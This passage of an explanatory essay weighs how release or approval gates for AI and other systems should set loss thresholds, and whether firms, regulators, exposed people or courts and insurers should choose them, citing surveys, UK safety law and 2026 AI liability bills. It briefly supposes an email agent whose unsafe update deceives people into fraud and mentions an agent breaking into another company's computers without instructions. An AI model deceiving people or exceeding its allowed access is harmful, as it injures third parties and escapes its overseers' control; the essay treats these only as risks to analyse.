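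A sum also lets tiny benefits to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few. Suppose a feature is worth two cents to each of a billion users, or $20 million in total, and will cause two deaths. At $9.1 million each, the deaths come to $18.2 million, so the sum favours the feature. Many people find this result monstrous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Colleagues can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Most people would do so no matter how many viewers were watching.

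The sum is easier to defend if nobody knows who will die and the people at risk are those who benefit. Two expected deaths among a billion users are a risk of 2 in a billion each, or a loss of 1.8 cents per user at the same value of life. Each user would accept that risk for a benefit of two cents if they valued risk as workers do on average. If the two expected deaths instead come from a 1 in 100 risk to each of 200 people who never use the feature, this defence fails, but the total is the same, so a gate that records only totals can't distinguish the two cases.

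Refusing all such trades can also do harm. Viscusi cites an example from Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court, in which a regulation costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years. That is $250 million per life, and the same money could probably save many more people elsewhere. A compromise is to ignore very small benefits when somebody's life is at stake, or to give severe losses extra weight. Choosing the cutoff or the weight is another value judgment.

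Some losses are also irreversible. A company can release a held feature next week, but it cannot undo a death or recover private data that thousands of people have copied. The expected-loss calculation can partly account for this if the gate can run a limited trial as well as approve or hold. At a 1% risk, approving the email update has an expected loss of 10, and holding it has one of about 15. A month's trial on a few accounts would be better than either if it carried a loss of 2 and reliably revealed whether the update is unsafe.

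Besanson makes reversibility part of the rule. In the sample settings for an agent that buys supplies, a purchase of €50,000 or more waits for a human, and the software refuses it if nobody answers within 600 seconds. The time limit resembles an impact tolerance in banking. Treating refusal as the safe choice is reasonable for most purchases, but not for an urgent medicine, because delay can also do irreversible harm.

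Averages are also a poor guide to losses too large to recover from. A firm that approves thousands of small code changes will come close to its expected loss. A society that accepts a small chance of losing a large part of its population either suffers the loss or escapes it, and the average describes neither outcome. Assigning a very high loss to such an event makes the gate stricter, but its decisions then depend almost entirely on one figure that nobody can check.

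The last objection is that some things should not be for sale at any price. Besanson gives a mathematical version of it. Suppose an action brings a gain G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it breaks a rule and incurs a penalty M. Its expected return is

(1 − ε)·G − ε·M

which is positive whenever ε is below G / (G + M). This is the threshold formula again, with G as the loss from a needless hold and M as the loss from a false approval. However large the penalty, a small enough chance of breaking the rule is worth taking. With G = 1 and M = 100, the agent should take any chance below about 1%. No finite loss constant can therefore express "never". Besanson's solution is to keep such rules out of the sum and have the software block the action whatever it would gain.

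This works well if software can tell for certain whether an action breaks the rule, as with a purchase over a set amount that nobody has approved. It works less well for a feature that might hurt someone, because the probability of harm is never zero and a rule against any chance of harm would stop every feature. A right against harm then has to become a limit on risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death per year for any third party. Unlike a total, such a limit protects each person, but somebody still has to choose the number.

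Enforcing a limit also involves tradeoffs. In Besanson's simulation of 1,000 purchases, about 27 broke a strict rule when the company checked only afterwards, and none did when the software checked every purchase perfectly in advance. When the check missed 10% of violations and the enforcement software failed 5% of the time, between three and four got through. Better checks would reduce that number but cost more, so the company has to decide how much to spend on preventing violations it has declared unacceptable.

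A limit also has to protect both the people an approval could harm and the people a hold could harm. If a regulator barred any sepsis software with more than a 1% risk of being unsafe, the rule would block the update with the 5% risk. By the figures in that example, patients and the company together would lose almost four times as much if the update were held as they would if it were approved. The patients who went without warnings would have as strong a claim to protection as those a faulty version might harm.

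## Who should have the authority to set the constants

Somebody has to choose the constants, however a gate's owner counts losses. The four main candidates are the firm that runs the gate, a public regulator, the people exposed to the risk, and the courts and insurers that make firms pay for harm.

Experts mostly reject giving the job to firms or governments alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey run in autumn 2024 by researchers from Oxford, the OECD (an intergovernmental body) and other institutions. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

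| Who should set thresholds for advanced AI | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The claim that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest of the 98 statements. But the researchers asked about thresholds in general, not loss constants, and did not offer courts or insurers as options. A panel is easy to support because everyone has a say. A high score for a panel also does not show how its members should settle disagreements.

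### The firm

The argument for the firm runs as follows:

1. The right constants depend on details of the system, which the firm knows best.
2. Those details change quickly, and the firm can revise its numbers faster than anyone else.
3. The firm loses money from both kinds of mistake, so it has a reason to set the numbers well.
4. The firm should therefore set them.

Meta's stricter blocking limits at weekends and around Black Friday are good evidence for the first two claims. A regulator could hardly approve each change in time and would have no reason to know the engineers' schedules.

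However, knowing the system helps a firm estimate how much harm a mistake would do, but it doesn't help the firm judge how much that harm matters. Even for the estimate, the firm lacks some of the facts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable.

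A firm that can revise its numbers quickly can also loosen them quickly. If a feature has an estimated risk of 3% against a threshold of 2%, and the firm raises the threshold to 4% that afternoon, the threshold hasn't constrained anything. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and that fixing a limit in advance can prevent this. A firm could keep most of the benefit of speed by tightening a threshold immediately but loosening it only after a delay or with an outsider's consent.

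The claim about incentives fails when other people bear much of the loss. For example, a threshold based on the email company's own losses is more than ten times too high. The experts in the survey shared this concern, giving their second-highest score, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. The case for letting the firm set the constants is much stronger when a gate sorts bug reports between two of its own teams, because the firm bears the whole loss from either mistake.

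### A public regulator

The argument for a regulator starts from who suffers the harm:

1. Much of the harm from a false approval falls on the public.
2. A regulator has more legitimacy and better incentives than a firm to decide how much risk the public should bear.
3. A regulator can express its decision as a number and check that firms follow it.
4. A regulator should therefore set the constants.

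Koessler and colleagues make this argument for frontier AI. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, because firms do not bear the full cost of harm to the public. Until regulators act, they want companies to set the limits themselves, in three steps:

1. Define a risk threshold.
2. Use it to help set capability thresholds, by working out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back.
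3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

In an invented example, the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of a devastating attack, and the company expects 20 groups a year to try to use its model for one. Without safeguards, the risk stays within the limit only if each group has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If the model gives each group a 5% chance, which is 1,000 times higher, the company may release it only with safeguards that stop at least 99.9% of attempts.

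Koessler and colleagues prefer this indirect route because abilities are easier to test than risk. But the capability threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the risk would be about ten times the limit, and no test of the model would reveal the error. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. The surveyed experts gave a score of zero to a strict rule against releasing any system above a risk threshold.

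The paper also treats the tradeoff between the two kinds of mistake as a value judgement, which it describes as setting the expected ratio of false negatives (dangerous models that pass) to false positives (safe models that the company stops). DeKay showed that a ratio of errors is a poor target. However, Koessler and colleagues base their reasoning on how bad each error would be. They want a larger safety margin where the harm is greater and harder to reverse, which amounts to a higher R.

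#### Objections to the regulator

The public also bears much of the loss from a false hold. In the sepsis example, patients lose 19 times as much as the company when it holds a safe update. A regulator that looked only at the harm from approvals would tighten that company's gate, which is already too strict.

A regulator's incentives are not always better. People blame regulators for accidents they allowed, but rarely for benefits they delayed. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) describes a nuclear industry in which this has led to too much caution. The nuclear regulator could not consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power. Its target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites was 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. The government is not a neutral judge, because it wants more reactors. Still, a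 regulator that cannot consider the benefits of a power station will underestimate the harm of stopping one. The government plans to let the regulator consider climate, national security and growth.

Firms can also try to set the threshold a regulator must use. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but it does so to decide what companies must disclose, not to limit when the state may act. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft put the company's business interests ahead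 of safety. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A month earlier, advocacy groups had asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Regulators also probably do not know how to choose a number. Koessler and colleagues found that most had copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

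Still, such limits can express a clear judgement about losses. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, and 1 in 10 million per year for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the rule in effect treats it as a hundred times as bad.

At the AI Action Summit, where officials and companies met people from the nuclear and aviation industries, participants disagreed about whether AI regulators could write similar rules. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which describes those talks and has the same title as the paper by Koessler and colleagues, reports that some participants thought AI too new and too general for such precise limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Participants acknowledged that thresholds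 contain value judgements, which a precise probability can hide. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to help set them.

#### Britain's gross disproportion rule

British safety law is an example of a cost ratio set by the state. A firm must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule dates from a 1949 coal mine case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, express the test as a "disproportion factor", the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the firm can refuse. As rules of thumb, HSE specialists use up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

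HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 in prevented deaths and injuries. If that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000.

For an approval gate, the safety measure is holding the submission. If D is the disproportion factor, the gate should hold unless (1 − p)·C_FH is more than D times p·C_FA. The rule is then to approve when p ≤ 1 / (1 + D·R), so the factor multiplies the cost ratio. For the friend-suggestion feature, with R = 50, it has these effects:

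| Disproportion factor | Effective cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 150 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.2% |

The state sets only the multiplier here, so somebody still has to estimate C_FA and C_FH. HSE publishes values for some harms, such as £1,336,800 for a death at 2003 prices. It also specifies whose losses count. The benefits of a measure include lower risks to workers, the public and the wider community, but only the firm's costs are counted.

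This asymmetry makes sense for a chemical plant, where the owner pays for most safety measures. A regulator that applied it to the sepsis software would ignore the patients' losses from delay. The cost ratio would be 1,000 / 10, or 100, and a factor of 10 would raise it to 1,000. The threshold would then be 0.1%, compared with 16.7% if the regulator counted everyone's losses.

The ratio is also less definite than the table suggests. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes "gross", and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Some lawyers object to the test itself. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judgment, *Quantum v Baker*, that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. A 2025 government taskforce proposed asking simply what is proportionate. The UK government instead said in March 2026 that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in law for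 the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year.

US senators have considered a similar duty for AI developers, but without a set ratio. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unless the law said how much cost is reasonable, the secretary or the courts would have to decide.

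### The people exposed

A third argument gives the decision to those who could be hurt:

1. The people exposed to a risk know best how bad each loss would be for them.
2. Nobody should impose a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
3. People's different answers can be combined into one rule.
4. The people exposed should therefore set the constants.

The survey of heart patients supports the first claim, because no company's accounts would show how patients weigh a longer life against complications. But people may not know how likely a harm is or what it would be like. Patients' tolerance for a device varied with their experience of one. Some experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues similarly said that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give useful advice on thresholds. Input from the public scored 0.66 in that survey, compared with 1.43 for academic and research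 institutions and 1.04 for the people most affected. This objection is weaker if researchers ask people only how much a harm matters and leave its probability to others.

Consent is a harder problem because the email agent's future victims are unknown and cannot be asked. Even where everyone can be identified, requiring each person's consent lets one person block an update that would help thousands. Patients who would go without better sepsis warnings if an update were blocked have not consented to that risk either. A sample of people in a similar position can represent those exposed but cannot consent on their behalf.

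#### Combining different answers

Suppose five people exposed to the friend-suggestion feature give cost ratios of 4, 9, 19, 49 and 199. Their thresholds are 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.5%. The feature has a 4% risk.

| How the answers are combined | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the cost ratios (56) | 1.8% | Stop |
| Average of the thresholds | 7.5% | Approve |
| Median | 5% | Approve |
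| Most cautious answer | 0.5% | Stop |
| Approve only if all five agree | 0.5% | Stop |
| Stop only if all five agree | 20% | Approve |

An average reflects how strongly people feel, but one person can distort it. If the most cautious person answered 999 instead of 199, the average ratio would rise from 56 to 216 and the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. The median would stay the same, which makes it hard to manipulate, but also means the two most cautious people could face much worse harm than the others without affecting the result.

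Taking the most cautious answer protects them but lets one person decide for everyone. Requiring all five to agree before approval has the same effect. If all five must instead agree before the gate stops a feature, the least cautious person decides. The effect of a unanimity rule therefore depends on what happens when people disagree, and whoever chooses that default favors either the most cautious person or the least cautious one.

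A firm could also add up everyone's losses in dollars, as in a social count. Suppose each of the first four people would lose $100 from a false hold and the fifth would lose $10. Given their ratios, a false approval would cost the five $10,090 in total and a false hold $410. The combined ratio is about 25 and the threshold is 3.9%, so the gate narrowly stops the feature. This method gives more influence to people with more at stake, but it requires comparing one person's losses with another's.

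#### Finding a deployment that everyone accepts

Requiring unanimity looks less restrictive if a firm can mix options instead of choosing one. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a firm that can split its traffic between models, for example by sending 90% to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder privately scores every option between 0 and 1 and accepts a mix if its average score reaches their personal minimum. In the paper's example, each option alone falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum, but one mix is acceptable to all of them.

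| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mix of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The firm never sees the scores. It only asks stakeholders whether they would accept a particular mix, and they answer yes or no. The basic method works like this:

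1. Propose a mix and ask each stakeholder about it.
2. If someone refuses, ask that person about other mixes until the exact boundary between what they accept and what they refuse is clear.
3. Find a new mix that respects every boundary learned so far, and propose that.
4. Stop when everyone accepts, or when no mix fits the known boundaries.

Choo and colleagues prove that this method always finds an acceptable mix if one exists, and otherwise shows that none does. For instance, if one person wants at least 60% of the traffic to go to one option and another wants at least 60% to go to a different option, no mix satisfies both. The firm then knows it needs a better option, such as a model with stronger safeguards, rather than more negotiation. The method also avoids comparing one person's losses with another's.

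This approach has limits as a way to set an AI system's risk level. For any method that is always right, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so a firm could consult a few dozen representatives but not millions of users. The proof assumes honest answers, but a stakeholder could demand more by overstating their minimum. It also assumes that people judge a mix by its average, but someone whose request goes to the riskier model may not be comforted that most requests go elsewhere.

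### Courts and insurers

The last argument tries to avoid choosing constants in advance:

1. If a firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, its own losses match everyone's losses, and it will choose the right threshold by itself.
2. Courts can measure harm more accurately after it has happened than anyone can predict it.
3. Firms can pay for the harm, or buy insurance at a price that reflects the risk.
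4. Nobody therefore has to state a number before a release.

US courts already have a rule for comparing the cost of care with the risk of harm. It comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

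B < P·L

For a gate, the precaution is holding the submission. The burden B is then (1 − p)·C_FH, and the expected loss P·L is p·C_FA. Approving is negligent when p is above 1 / (1 + R), which is the threshold formula. A court that applies the Hand formula therefore checks the gate's decision using the court's own estimates of the constants. Britain's rule is stricter because its disproportion factor is above 1, the value implied by the Hand formula.

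#### What liability leaves out

A firm rarely pays for all the harm it causes. The email agent's victims may never learn which company's software deceived them, and courts usually award much less for a death than the value of a statistical life. Liability also does little to prevent false holds, because a patient can hardly sue a company for failing to release an update. Making the sepsis company pay for all the harm from a false approval would raise its cost ratio from 80 to 100, even though counting everyone's losses gives a ratio of 5.

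Courts learn facts that nobody knew before an accident, but they also judge with hindsight, as in the Pinto case. A jury may therefore overestimate P, the probability of the accident before it happened.

#### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters firms least from the worst harms, because a firm can lose no more than it owns. Suppose an unsafe model would do $10 billion of damage, holding back a safe one would cost $10 million, and the firm has assets of $1 billion. If we count all the damage, R is 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%. The firm counts only the $1 billion it can lose, so its own R is 100 and its threshold is about 1%. It will release models with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

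Compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $10 million for a release with a 0.1% risk, about as much as the firm would lose by holding a safe model. The firm would then hold anything riskier. But this only works if the insurer can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. If it charges every firm the same premium, a firm gains nothing by being careful. Car insurers can learn this from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

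The state also has to decide how much cover to require, so it still has to set a number, though a different one. The UK government requires nuclear operators to have financial cover up to a fixed liability limit. If the limit were $2 billion in the example above, the firm and its insurer together would act as if R were 200, not 1,000. Some harms would exceed the assets of any firm or insurer, so the threat of paying for them cannot make anyone careful enough.

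#### Current proposals on liability

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This would seem to cover an agent that broke into another company's computers without instructions, but it is less clear that it would cover a fraudster's deliberate use of the email agent. Making developers pay for some harm to outsiders would raise their private cost of a false approval. Firms that cannot pay would still be a problem unless developers also had to carry enough insurance.

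A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after incidents with AI agents, some of which occurred during testing, before any commercial release.

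### Combining the four answers

The four can share the work if each supplies the part of a constant it is best placed to judge. For the email agent, the company could estimate how many people an unsafe update would expose to fraud, and a panel of likely victims could say how much each fraud matters. A regulator could use both answers to set a maximum risk, and the company could choose a stricter threshold. If courts then made the company pay for the fraud that still occurred, the claims would help show whether its estimates were too low.

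Authority could also be divided by level of risk, as it is in British nuclear safety. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, whatever the cost of reducing it. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator sets the outer limits, and the operator works out the details between them. In the survey, a limit for unacceptable risk scored 1.25, a limit for broadly acceptable risk 0.91, and the gross disproportion rule 0.90.

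But while a maximum risk can stop the email company from approving too much, it cannot make the sepsis company approve more. To do that, a regulator would need a way to reward useful releases or to reduce the company's liability for reasonable ones.

A regulator and the people exposed to a risk can also reach opposite decisions from the same figures. A regulator that minimises total losses would approve the email update with a 1% risk, even though strangers bear nearly all the expected harm. If those strangers had a veto, they would have no reason to approve it. The company could offer to compensate them, but it would first have to identify them.

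Regulation and liability conflict if a firm obeys the regulator's limit and still does harm. If obeying the limit is a complete defence in court, the firm has no financial reason to be safer than the limit requires, and victims may get no compensation. If it is no defence, a jury can in effect replace the regulator's number with a stricter one after the harm has happened.

A regulator can check a cost ratio much more easily if the firm writes it down, but in a lawsuit the same document could help persuade a jury that the firm put a price on people's lives. Lawmakers could bar the document as evidence, but victims would then lose one of the best ways to show that a firm had counted only its own losses.
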